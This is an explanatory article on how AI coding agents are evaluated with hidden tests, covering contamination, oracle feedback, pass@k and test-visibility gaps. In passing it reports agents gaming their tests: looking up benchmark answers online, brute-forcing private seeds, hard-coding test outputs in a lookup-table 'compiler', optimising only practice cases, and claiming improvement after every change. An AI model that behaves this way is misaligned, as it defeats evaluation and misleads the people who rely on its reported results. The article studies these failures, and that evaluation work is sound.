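# Hidden test sets and generalisation to unseen task families in AI agent evaluation

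## How AI agents are tested and what is hidden from them

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model reads a file or runs a command, receives the result, and continues until it finishes the task or hits a limit. Companies use agents to repair software, search the web, serve customers and analyse data. To measure how well an agent does this work, an evaluator (a university group, a testing company, or the agent's own developer) builds a benchmark, a set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. The evaluator usually scores each attempt with tests that the agent cannot see while it works, and sometimes also keeps whole tasks secret.

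Ghosh (2026), in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, describes an evaluation as setting tasks for a system, checking what it answers or does, and turning the checks into a score. Early tests of language models were mostly one prompt and one answer. Rogge (2026), in *Evaluating agents on the Hub*, describes a current task as a whole software project that takes the model tens or hundreds of tool calls. That leaves more room for things to go wrong. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran 21,730 agent attempts across nine benchmarks and found agents that booked flights with the wrong credit card. Agents can also get stuck in a loop, and a test that checks one answer to one prompt would catch neither failure.

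### The parts of an agent test

A language model on its own only produces text. The scaffold, often called a "harness", is the software around it that supplies its prompts, tools and memory and carries out the commands it writes. Model and scaffold together make the agent, so, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains, an agent's score measures both together. Changing the scaffold can change the score substantially. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, give examples from a set of 500 software-repair tasks. A custom scaffold raised Claude 3.7's score from 62.3% to 70.2%, and GPT-4o scored 23% in one scaffold and 33.2% in another. These are old models, but a headline that names only the model still leaves out part of what the evaluator tested.

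The environment is whatever the agent acts on. For a coding task, it is usually a container, a sealed and reproducible copy of a computer system with the project already installed. The specification is everything the evaluator tells the agent about what counts as success. The grader is the program or person that decides whether the attempt succeeded, and a good one checks the result instead of relying on the agent's own account. In Anthropic's example, an agent says it has booked a flight, and the grader checks the database for a reservation.

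A task's tests can fail to match its instructions. Some tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, asked for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests checked only one path, so an agent could write a correct script and still fail by saving it elsewhere.

### One task, from issue to score

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built SWE-bench, the best-known coding benchmark, from the public history of 12 Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Users of these projects report bugs and request features by filing "issues". Programmers respond with "pull requests", which are proposed changes to the code, and the project's maintainers merge the ones they accept. The researchers started with about 90,000 pull requests and kept those that had been merged, resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without the programmer's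 fix, and kept only the cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks.

Each pull request provides both parts of the marking scheme. Its changes to test files become the "test patch", and the remaining changes, which are the human fix, become the "gold patch", or reference solution.

One example is the task sphinx-8713, which concerns Sphinx, a program that builds documentation. A user reported that the heading "Other Parameters" was formatted wrongly when `napoleon_use_param`, a setting in one of Sphinx's extensions, was on. The issue included a snippet of the suspect code and examples that reproduce the error. The agent gets the issue text as its specification, along with the repository as it stood just before the fix, but not the gold patch or the test patch.

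What happens next depends on the scaffold. SWE-agent, a common one, offers a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time, an editing tool that checks for simple errors, and a search tool. With these the agent looks for the faulty function and changes it. Its final product is a patch, a file that lists which lines to remove and which to add. Grading then runs without the agent:

1. The evaluator resets a copy of the repository to its state before the fix and installs it.
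2. The evaluator adds the test patch, which the agent has never seen.
3. The evaluator applies the agent's patch. If it will not apply even after an automatic clean-up, the score is zero.
4. The evaluator runs the tests and compares the results with two lists drawn up in advance.

One list holds the fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the old code and pass after the fix. The other holds the pass-to-pass tests, which passed before the fix and must still pass, to check that it hasn't broken anything else. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. The agent resolves the task only if every test on both lists passes, and a test missing from the results counts as a failure. The benchmark score is the share of tasks resolved.

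On sphinx-8713, a model called SWE-Llama found the right function and still scored zero. It rewrote the function as if the setting were always on. One of the hidden tests builds the documentation with the setting off, and it caught the mistake at once. (SWE-Llama was not an agent in the present sense. It answered in one go, and the researchers had put the files that needed editing into its prompt.)

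This strict rule discards information. Jimenez and colleagues sort patches that apply into six outcomes, ranging from a full fix to a change that leaves the code worse than before. Only a full fix receives credit, so a patch that fixes the bug but breaks something else gets none. Some newer benchmarks give partial credit. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) uses weighted criteria and a few "blockers" for faults that would make a maintainer refuse the change.

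An issue written for fellow programmers can also be a poor specification, since it may leave out details that the tests depend on. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), a harder successor to SWE-bench from the data company Scale AI, is meant to fix this. Each task comes with a rewritten problem statement, a list of requirements and, where needed, an "interface" that names the functions the tests will call. One task is to add Google Books as a source of book data for Open Library, an online catalogue. Among many other requirements, the code must log a warning and skip the book if a search returns more than one match. The people who write these lists work from the hidden tests, so the agent learns a good deal about what the tests check without seeing them.

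An agent's score on hidden tests depends on the specification it is given. When Deng and colleagues removed the requirements and the interface and left only the problem statement, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attributed the drop to tests that reject workable code because it does not match the one solution the tests were written for.

### Two things called "hidden"

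In the Sphinx task, the agent sees the task but not the tests. This is the usual meaning of "hidden", and *Kozuchi Agent* (2026), a report on a software-repair agent, uses the word this way when it describes SWE-bench's "hidden test suite". But SWE-bench's tests are hidden only from the agent, and only during the run. Anyone else can download them, along with the reference fixes.

When a whole task is withheld, the evaluator keeps the issue, the tests and the reference solution in a private split, so outsiders do not know the questions. The agent still sees the task once the run begins.

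SWE-bench Pro uses both devices. Its 1,865 tasks fall into three sets, which share no repositories:

- The public set has 731 tasks from 11 open-source repositories. Scale AI released all of it.
- The held-out set has 858 tasks from 12 other open-source repositories. Scale AI keeps it private, for checking later whether developers have overfitted to the public set.
- The commercial set has 276 tasks from 18 private repositories that belonged to start-up companies. Scale AI publishes the scores but not the code.

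| Set | The agent, during a run | The model, during training | The agent's developer | The public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public (731) | Sees the task, not the tests | Nothing hidden; licences discourage use | Sees everything | Sees everything |
| Held-out (858) | Sees the task, not the tests | Task write-ups hidden; source code is open | Sees no tasks | Sees no tasks |
| Commercial (276) | Sees the task, not the tests | Code and tasks hidden | Sees only scores | Sees only scores |

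For the first two sets, Scale AI chose projects under "copyleft" licences, which oblige anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source, in the hope that AI companies will leave such code out of their training data for legal reasons. The licences discourage training on the code but don't prevent it. The held-out tasks are secret, but the code they came from, including the human fixes, is open source. Only the commercial set keeps the code private, and even then the evaluator has to send the issue and parts of the code to the model developer's servers if the model runs only there.

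Scores were lower on the commercial set than on the public set at launch. Scale AI's announcement, *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), reports that Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% on the public set and 17.8% on the commercial set, while GPT-5 scored 23.1% and 14.9%. Scale AI interprets the lower scores as a truer measure of generalisation. They may be, but start-up code may also be harder to work on, and the averages can't distinguish between these explanations because the two sets use different repositories.

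The first column of the table also describes what evaluators intend, and agents can sometimes find what was meant to be hidden. Git, which stores a project's code, also stores its history, so an agent can look up the fix if the evaluator leaves later history in the container. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a scientific model, reports altering the official SWE-bench Pro environment for this reason. Agents with internet access can also look up answers. Kapoor and colleagues caught agents searching for the benchmark on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, where the answers were, instead of solving the task.

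Newer benchmarks tend to publish a sample of their tasks and keep the rest private. Pigott released 24 of ExpertCrowd-SWE's 100 tasks, with their environments and graders, and withheld the other 76. Outsiders can inspect how the grading works, while most of the tasks stay unseen. The top scores in November 2026 were 67.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 63.7% for GPT-6 Astra, a difference that was not statistically significant.

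### Why evaluators withhold anything

Overfitting is one of the two original reasons. A system overfits a test when its builders fit it so closely to the test's tasks that its score rises faster than its ability. This can happen even if nobody sees the answers. If a team tries thirty versions of a prompt on the same 731 tasks and keeps the best, that version's lead is partly real and partly luck, and the luck will not carry over to the next project. The standard remedy is to tune on one set of tasks and report results on another, and Jimenez and colleagues supplied 225 development tasks from six other repositories for this purpose. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), which drew issues from a wider range of projects, reports a possible sign of overfitting. The best agent resolved 22.96% of issues from repositories that SWE-bench also uses and 18.89% of those from other repositories, although the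 other repositories were generally smaller and simpler. A four-point gap is weak evidence, and it could also arise without any tuning if the models had been trained on data from the SWE-bench repositories.

That second possibility is contamination, where the model's training data contained the test tasks or their answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares it to giving students the problems and solutions before an exam. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that human experts had checked. In one of them, django-11099, a web framework wrongly accepts usernames that end in a line break, and the fix swaps one symbol for another in two lines of code. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix exactly when given only the task's identifier. OpenAI found that every leading model it probed could reproduce reference fixes or details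 of the problem text for at least some tasks. Hiding the tests during the run does not prevent this, because the model has already learned the answer in training. The task itself has to be kept out of the training data. Jimenez and colleagues looked for contamination in 2023 by comparing models' results on issues from before and after the start of that year, and found little difference for most models. But the best of those models solved fewer than 5% of the tasks, so any effect of memorisation would have been hard to detect.

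OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro. It later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit in which about 30% of the public tasks were judged faulty. By then, leading models' scores on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of that rise must reflect ability, but nobody can tell from the public set how much comes from tuning and how much from memorisation.

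Even a perfectly clean score leaves three questions open for someone deciding whether to use an agent. The first is what the score implies about performance in deployment, where there is usually no sealed test set for the job. The second is whether the score carries over to new kinds of task that require different tools and methods. The third is what calibration and mechanistic results, which people often cite as further proof of ability, add to a hidden-test score. Calibration results compare an agent's stated confidence with how often it succeeds, and mechanistic results trace a behaviour to something inside the model or to a part of the agent system.

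## What evaluator-held tests can do that a deployed agent cannot

An evaluator marking a software repair already has the correct fix and tests that match it, which a user asking an agent to repair a live bug does not have. This difference does no harm if the evaluator uses the tests only to mark finished work. But in many experiments, the evaluator also uses them to point out the agent's mistakes or to pick the best of several attempts. The score then reflects the evaluator's help as well as the agent's ability, and the user won't have that help.

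### Privileged information

Privileged information is anything the evaluator knows about the right answer that neither the agent nor its user would know in deployment. The simplest example is a reference answer. SWE-bench's fail-to-pass tests also qualify, because a programmer wrote them alongside the true fix. Most of its pass-to-pass tests are old ones that the agent can find in the repository and run, so they aren't privileged.

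Evaluators also hold back other things. For each of its software tasks, *Relic* (2026), a paper on multi-agent collaboration, keeps hidden tests, a list of requirements that only the evaluator sees, and a finished reference implementation. In planning tasks, the privileged information may be the state of a simulator. The simulator in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) reports the exact step at which a proposed path runs into a wall. A random seed, the number that starts a random generator, can also be privileged, because anyone who has it can regenerate the hidden test cases. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, describes an agent that tried and failed to find the private seeds by brute force.

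Information can be privileged even if it falls well short of an answer. *Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) compared ways of choosing which software tools to show an agent. An agent built on Gemma 4 succeeded on every task when it received the list of tools that the reference solution uses, and on 93.3% of tasks with a trained tool selector. Rai treats the perfect score as a ceiling because the list reveals the solution's plan.

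What counts as privileged also depends on the deployment. Acceptance tests that a customer supplies with every request are part of the job, so the agent may use them freely. But if the customer would never write such tests, an evaluator who lets the agent use them is giving it outside help.

### Why only scoring leaves the agent on its own

An evaluator can use privileged information to score a finished attempt, to give feedback during a run, to decide when to stop, to choose among attempts, or to supply labels for training and tuning. Of these, only scoring leaves a performance that the agent could repeat alone. The argument has five premises:

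1. A score describes whatever produced the submitted work. If the hidden tests influenced what the agent submitted, they are part of what the score measures.
2. An agent can repeat a procedure in deployment only if it has everything the procedure needs.
3. By definition, it does not have the privileged information there.
4. Scoring uses that information after the work is final. Without the tests, the agent would have handed in the same patch, and only the mark would be missing.
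5. Feedback, stopping and selection use the information before the work is final. Without the tests, the agent might have handed in something else.

The fourth premise fails if the team developing the agent receives the hidden-test scores. When the team overfits by keeping whichever version scores best, its submission depends partly on the hidden tests, even though the agent had no access to them during any single run.

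Labels that a developer uses before deployment are a middle case. If the developer trains an agent on a thousand tasks with known answers and then releases it, the agent keeps what it learned and can repeat its score on fresh tasks without help. But it gets no new labels, so it can't keep improving in the same way, and nothing will correct it if the work changes. The planning paper distinguishes between using a simulator in training and using one at test time. One of its baselines queries the simulator about each plan at test time, which the paper presents as an upper bound. Its own method queries the simulator only in training and afterwards needs a single pass through the model. The same reasoning applies to labels that researchers use to recalibrate an agent's confidence or to train probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal states.

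### Feedback and stopping

Researchers first ran into this problem in experiments on self-correction. In a typical experiment, a model answers a question, reviews its answer, and answers again. Several papers reported large gains from this. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced some of the best-known gains to "oracle labels", meaning that the experimenters had used the correct answer to decide when the model should stop revising.

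They ran the procedure with and without labels. With labels, GPT-3.5's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without them, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer, and its score fell to 74.7% after two rounds. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, the score rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with labels and fell to 41.8% without them.

Self-correction cannot lower a score when the loop uses labels to determine when to stop. It ends at a right answer, so the model cannot change that answer to a wrong one, and a wrong answer gets another try. A model that revised its answers at random would therefore also appear to correct itself.

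Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, measured how much a single bit of privileged information helps a model. They told five models only whether each answer to a four-option maths question was right or wrong. All five scored 1.1 to 7.4 percentage points higher than when they reviewed their answers unaided. But the models often made poor use of being told they were wrong. Guessing at random among the other three options would correct a third of the wrong answers. GPT-4o corrected 33.4%, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Large only about 17%, and DeepSeek-R1 the most, at 41.3%. For the weaker models, much of the gain came from leaving right answers alone, since the models kept 97% to 99.9% of those when given the signal. These are old models, but the researchers report that newer ones, including GPT-5.2, also failed to improve reliably through unaided reflection.

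Repeatedly telling a model that its answers are wrong can raise its score substantially. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), a small Llama model went from 21% to 67% on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, when the experimenters told it whenever its answer was wrong. A majority vote over ten answers, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers, reached 31%. Each "wrong" also rules out an option, so the model reached 67% partly by elimination.

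More detailed feedback can help even more. In *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction*, Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy (2026) asked an agent to write regular expressions, patterns that match certain strings of text. After each try, a program returned a string that the pattern wrongly matched or missed. The agent solved 90% of 30 tasks within four turns, compared with 27% when it tried to correct itself without these strings and 17% on the first try. To produce such a string, the program must already have a correct definition of what the pattern should match.

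The 90% is a useful measure of how well the agent repairs its work when someone shows it a concrete mistake. Users who spot wrong matches and paste them in might get a similar result, but those who can't spot them should expect something closer to the 27%.

### Choosing among several attempts

The effect of a privileged selector is easy to calculate. Suppose an agent succeeds on 30% of its attempts and makes up to five independent attempts at a task.

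If the agent submits one of the five at random, it has a 30% chance of being right, the same as for a single attempt.

If the evaluator's hidden tests choose, and the tests are perfect, a correct attempt wins whenever there is one. The agent fails only if all five attempts fail:

- chance that all five fail: 0.7^5 = 0.168
- chance that at least one succeeds: 1 − 0.168 = 0.832, or about 83%

Now give the agent a check that it could really run. The check accepts 90% of correct attempts but also 40% of wrong ones, and the agent submits the first attempt that the check accepts. Any single attempt has three possible outcomes:

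- correct and accepted: 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27
- wrong and accepted: 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28
- rejected: 1 − 0.27 − 0.28 = 0.45

An accepted attempt is therefore correct with probability 0.27 / 0.55 = 0.491. The check rejects all five attempts with probability 0.45^5 = 0.018, so the agent submits an answer with probability 0.982. The probability that it submits a correct answer is 0.982 × 0.491 = 0.482, or about 48%.

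So the same agent scores 30%, 48% or 83%, depending on how the attempt is chosen. With the imperfect check, more attempts barely raise the score, which can't exceed 49.1% even with unlimited attempts. With the perfect selector, it approaches 100%. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that checks written by GPT-6 Astra accepted 67.4% of valid solutions and rejected 94.6% of invalid ones. A check with those rates would raise the agent's score here to about 63%.

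Researchers usually report the perfect selector's figure as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@1 is the ordinary single-attempt score. To estimate pass@k for a task, they run N attempts, count the c that succeed, and work out the chance that a random draw of k attempts contains at least one success:

pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that all k draws are failures.

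*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) made repeated sampling prominent. On SWE-bench Lite, an open model solved 15.9% of issues with one attempt each. With 250 attempts per issue, at least one attempt succeeded on 56% of issues. The paper compared this with the 43% scored by the best single-attempt system of the time. The comparison is uneven because that system submitted one patch per issue, whereas the open model's correct patch had to be found among 250, and the hidden tests did that.

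Brown and colleagues recognise this problem elsewhere, distinguishing coverage (whether any attempt succeeds) from precision (whether a successful attempt can be identified). They measured both on maths problems. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised a small Llama model's coverage from 82.9% to 98.44%. When a majority vote or a reward model (a model trained to grade answers) chose the answer, the same increase in attempts raised the score from 40.50% to 41.41% at best.

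The 49.1% ceiling in the worked example is an instance of a general result. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that an agent that resamples until a check passes cannot be right more often than its passing attempts are. The researchers used the original tests from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, as the check, then ran a much larger test suite to see which passing programs were correct. Weaker models produced more programs that passed by luck or by a shortcut, and some of these models could not match a single GPT-4o attempt even with unlimited attempts. When the researchers also penalised wrong submissions, the best number of attempts was often below ten and sometimes zero.

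Unlike in the worked example, real tasks vary in difficulty. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 nano solved 67.0% of SWE-bench Verified tasks in a single attempt. If every task had a 67% chance of success, eight independent attempts would include a correct patch more than 99.9% of the time. In fact, eight attempts included a correct patch for only 79.0% of tasks, and sixteen attempts for 79.2%. The agent almost always solves some tasks and almost never solves others, so extra attempts help on relatively few.

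That leaves less for a privileged selector to add. Sunkaraneni and colleagues built a selector from language-model calls that criticise and compare patches without seeing the hidden tests, and it reached 76.4%. That is 78% of the gain from perfect selection, whereas the check in the worked example recovers about 34%. On another set of attempts, from the open model Qwen3.6-27B, the selector recovered only 24% of the possible gain, or 40% once it could read the repository. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) offers a way to tell whether the selector or the pool of attempts is poor in such cases. It keeps the pool fixed and compares the selector's verdict on each attempt with the official label.

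Results on open-ended engineering work fall in between. In OWE-Bench, taking the best of eight attempts after grading adds 13.7 to 18.3 points for the seven strongest models. Cole and colleagues also tried choosing the attempt that scored best on practice cases the agent could see. Where they could test this, it raised the hidden score by 6.4 points over a random choice, about half the gain from a perfect choice. On software tasks the share was only a third.

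### An agent loop judged from inside and outside

A long-running agent faces the selection problem every time it changes a product, because it must decide whether the change helped and then keep or discard it. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, kept the agent the same and varied only who approved its changes.

The agent's task was to edit a sign-up page to increase sign-ups. A simulator calculated how many of a fixed group of artificial users would sign up, based on four features of the page, such as its size and the number of steps. The agent could not reach the simulator over the network. Under the first of three arrangements, a change went live whenever the agent reported an improvement. Under the second, a stronger model decided whether a change went live after reading the files, the changes and its own past verdicts. Under the third, a change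 went live only if simulated sign-ups rose. Each arrangement ran three times, with six changes per run.

| Who approved changes | Approved changes that brought no improvement | Sign-ups at the end (33.3 at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | 56% | 76.7 |
| A stronger model | 44% | 86.7 |
| The simulator | 0%, by definition | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement after all 54 changes, so its approval did not help distinguish good changes from bad ones. The stronger model was more critical, but it also rejected 37.5% of the real improvements. Its reasons were sensible, but it could not have learned from the files how these users would respond. For example, it approved a short customer endorsement on the grounds that it added no clutter, and sign-ups fell by 10.

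Park and Choi then ran a task with five requirements for success, all of which anyone could check in the files. The stronger model's error rate fell from 44% to zero, while the agent's own error rate was still 50%. This is good evidence that the stronger model lacked information, not skill, on the first task. In another test, they removed the numbers from the simulator's feedback and returned only "accepted" or "rejected". The runs ended at 110.0 sign-ups, close to the 113.0 with full feedback, so a verdict alone may provide most of the benefit.

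The direction of the effect is more credible than the percentages. This was a pilot with one agent model and three runs per arrangement, and the size of the effect depends on how the researchers weighted the four features.

Whether the simulator's knowledge is privileged is also debatable, because a real company can count its sign-ups, and Park and Choi argue that it should use such counts to judge its agents. But real counts arrive late and vary by chance. The simulator returned a result after every change and tested each version on the same artificial users with the same random draws, so a bad change could not appear to succeed by luck. A deployed agent would get slower, noisier feedback, so the 113.0 probably overstates what it could achieve.

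### When the deployment has a near-perfect checker

Some deployments have an excellent checker. Lean, a language for writing formal proofs, has a checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows. A mathematician with a laptop can run the same checker as the evaluator. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time can then try five times, submit whatever Lean accepts, and achieve the 83% success rate in deployment.

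This is a fair objection to distrusting pass@k in every case, but the argument above still holds. The user has the same proof checker as the evaluator. Stroebl and colleagues likewise treat proof checkers as oracles, free of the false acceptances that limit resampling. But the user may not have a formal statement to prove. The Lean problems that Brown and colleagues used had already been translated into Lean. Someone who starts from a question in English must first translate it, and the checker will accept a correct proof even if the translated statement is wrong.

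Huang and colleagues allow that running the code gives a perfect verdict when the task description spells out the intended behaviour with unit tests, but this holds only to the extent that the tests cover what the user wants. The HumanEval programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger suite show how much unit tests can miss.

Performance targets can mislead an agent even though it can measure speed or cost for itself. In OWE-Bench, where tasks have such targets and no pass mark, finished work scored 18 points higher on the practice cases than on hidden ones. When asked to make a version of Python run faster, GPT-6.1 Sol sped up the practice programs instead of the language itself. A measured target can also be too narrow. Park and Choi's simulator rewarded the agent for removing an email check, a change the stronger model had rejected because it would bring in unverified sign-ups.

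A target is more trustworthy when future cases resemble those the agent can measure. In nine of the OWE-Bench tasks, the practice and hidden cases came from the same source, and on five of these the practice score was at most 3.1 points too high. Two other tasks required models that would work on new machines or in new regions, and their practice scores were 67 to 70 points too high. On the machine task, every attempt got a perfect practice score, so the agent could not have used the target to choose between them.

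## The checks available to a deployed agent

Few deployments have a proof checker or a simulator that scores every change. An agent that repairs software for a company has to rely on the tests already in the repository, tests it writes itself, the specification, a reviewer, a user who can answer questions and, eventually, reports of what broke after release. The table compares these with an evaluator's hidden tests.

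| Check | Source of its information | When the result arrives | Can the agent change it? | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | The reference solution | After the work is final | No | Readability, documentation, untested cases |
| Existing tests | What the project already did | During the work | Usually | The new behaviour |
| The agent's own tests | The agent's reading of the task | During the work | Yes | Mistakes in that reading |
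| Specification | What the requester wrote down | Before the work | No | Whatever the requester left out |
| Reviewer | The code and the project's standards | After submission | No | Faults that show only when the code runs |
| User | What the user wants | When the agent asks or the user looks | No | Faults the user doesn't notice |
| Failures after release | Real use | After the damage | No | Rare or silent faults |

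### Tests already in the repository

Existing tests are good at catching regressions, changes that break something that used to work. They can't show that a new feature works, because nobody has written tests for it yet. When a user reports a new bug, the existing tests usually pass even though the bug is present.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured how much such tests help. They built 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. The agent handles each request in a fresh conversation, working on the code that the earlier requests left behind. Hidden tests grade every request, but the agent never learns the results.

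In one experiment, an agent attempted the same request starting either from code by the project's developers or from code it had written itself for the earlier requests. Both versions had passed the hidden tests for all the earlier requests. The researchers ran the comparison once with the developers' tests for those requests left in the repository and once without them. For the two models with clean runs under both conditions, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, the visible tests raised success by 4 to 5 percentage points from either starting point. The gap in success between the two starting points changed by −0.4 to +1.5 points across the models compared, and none of these changes was distinguishable from zero.

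Existing tests therefore seem to help modestly, whoever wrote the code. Some of that help may come from the function names and conventions that test files reveal, which the next request relies on, rather than from checking. The result also depends on information that a deployed agent would lack. The agent had retried each earlier request until the hidden tests passed, whereas a deployed agent may be building on mistakes that nobody has found.

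### Tests the agent writes

An agent can write its own tests for the new behaviour, but if it misreads the request, the code and the tests can both contain the same mistake. Cuadron and Gupta found that agents submitted work once their own tests passed, and that these tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake.

The ten agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of the chains. Much of that drop comes from compounding the 5% failure rate. An agent that succeeds on 95% of requests gets through twenty without a miss 0.95^20 = 36% of the time, close to the 39% of chains that the agents finished with no miss and no regression. The 51% also includes chains in which the agent repaired the damage by the end. A controlled comparison gives better evidence that unnoticed mistakes do harm, because the same request failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often on code containing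 one than on the developers' code.

Yin and colleagues tested directly whether agents can turn a specification into a reliable check. In each of VerifierBench's 222 tasks, an agent receives the instruction and environment for a job and writes a program, called a verifier, that should accept every valid solution and reject every invalid one. The researchers then run the verifier on hidden cases: the reference solution, other valid solutions, ordinary errors and deliberate attempts to cheat. There are 4,993 such cases in all. The score is:

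score = % of valid solutions accepted + % of invalid solutions rejected − 100

A verifier scores 0 if it accepts everything or rejects everything, and 100 if it is perfect. Across 19 models in the same scaffold, scores ranged from 10.6 to 62.1, with GPT-6 Astra scoring highest. Every model was better at rejecting invalid work than at accepting valid work. On average, the models accepted 79.2% of valid solutions on tasks that check which tools an agent called, 40.2% on code, and 27.7% on tasks that check the state of a system afterwards.

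The results behind these averages varied sharply between tasks. In the records the researchers analysed in detail, about nine-tenths of the false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every solution to their task. In a separate batch of GPT-6 Astra runs, the verifier rejected every solution on roughly a third of the tasks. The model's checks were useless on those tasks but rejected few valid solutions on the rest. An agent whose verifier rejects every attempt can tell that something is wrong, but not whether the fault is in the attempts or in the verifier.

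For example, one agent wrote a verifier for the task of handling a customer's request to close a credit card. The agent's list of permitted operations left out a harmless lookup that the task allowed. All nine valid solutions in the hidden cases used this lookup, so the verifier rejected them all. The agent had tried the verifier on a solution of its own, but that solution didn't use the lookup either. The trial also failed because the agent had used up its budget for running code.

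Yin and colleagues traced 16 faulty verifiers to rules that the task did not justify. In eight cases, the agent had tested only solutions that the unjustified rule already allowed, and in the other eight it had never got a valid solution to pass. The researchers picked these cases to explain failures, so the even split doesn't show how common each problem is. The cases do suggest that an agent could confirm that at least one complete solution passes, then vary something the specification leaves open and see whether the solution still passes.

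### Visible tests of parts, hidden tests of the whole

Some customers supply tests with the request, so the agent does not have to write its own. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied how far an agent can go wrong while passing such tests. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent writes a whole program from scratch. The reference programs range from about 1,500 lines for a parser for JSON, a common data format, to about 110,000 lines for an operating-system kernel.

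The agent receives a specification, skeleton code and a set of visible tests that it can run as often as it likes. Each visible test covers a single feature. For a database, one test might select rows, another join two tables and a third group the results. The hidden tests combine features, for example in a query that joins two tables, groups by a column from one of them and filters the groups. The specification says that people will use the program in this way, and the reference version passes both sets of tests. The measure of interest is the gap between the two pass rates:

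Δ = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

One database passed every visible test and 35% of the hidden ones, so its gap was 65 points.

The researchers used three coding tools: Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode. An outer program repeatedly prompted the tool for revisions and selected which version to build on. Visible scores were nearly perfect for both strong and weak models, but hidden scores varied widely, so no one could have told the sound programs from the broken ones by the visible results alone. Claude Code, running the now superseded Opus 4.6, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points between its visible and hidden scores.

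The gap grew with program size, measured by the length of the reference version. The body of the paper reports a rise of about 27 points in the 90th percentile of the gap for every tenfold increase in code size. Only one run in ten has a gap above the 90th percentile, so this figure describes the bad cases rather than the typical run. The abstract gives 28 points for "the gap" without specifying the statistic. The paper reports that the average gap also rose with size, but doesn't give a figure.

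The fit is loose, with an R² of 0.21, so code size accounts for about a fifth of the variation. Most of the short tasks are in Python and nearly all the long ones are in C, so the language may explain part of the trend. Even so, the largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

### Reward hacking, or a failure to build the whole?

Zhao and colleagues call Δ the "reward hacking gap". Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without achieving what the measure stands for. In one clear case from their runs, Codex was asked to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. The resulting "compiler" recognised each test program and printed the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

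The outer program made this worse by selecting the lookup table over a genuine compiler that the agent had written earlier in the same run. The compiler passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the lookup table had a higher visible score.

But deliberate exploits like this were rare. Much more often, the agent wrote each feature separately and never built the shared code the features needed to work together. In the database with the 65-point gap, the grouping code could not find columns that came from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues write that this was not deliberate.

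A gap can arise without gaming. Suppose an agent fixes each feature until its visible test passes, and each feature then works on 95% of new inputs. If failures are independent, a hidden test that combines four features passes 0.95^4 = 81% of the time. The visible score is 100%, so the gap is 19 points. Larger programs have more parts that must work together, which could explain why the gap grows with code size. Weaker models also had larger gaps, as one would expect if the cause is limited ability.

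The researchers also added tests of combined features to the visible set. This should have closed most of the gap if the agents could already build a working whole and only lacked a reason to. On the SQL database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, although that task has only 11 hidden tests, so each is worth 9 points. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points. On several other tasks it barely changed, which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign that the combinations were hard to build.

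Another of their cases fits the label poorly. Claude's C Compiler is a separate 186,000-line project that Claude Opus 4.6 built under human supervision, using a public suite of C programs as its tests. The compiler scored 97.8% on SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% on the hidden ones. Nearly all of the 14.5-point gap came from invalid programs it should have rejected, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. The public suite contained only valid programs, so nothing in development had exposed the problem. The compiler's builders never used SpecBench's visible tests, so the agent can't have gamed them.

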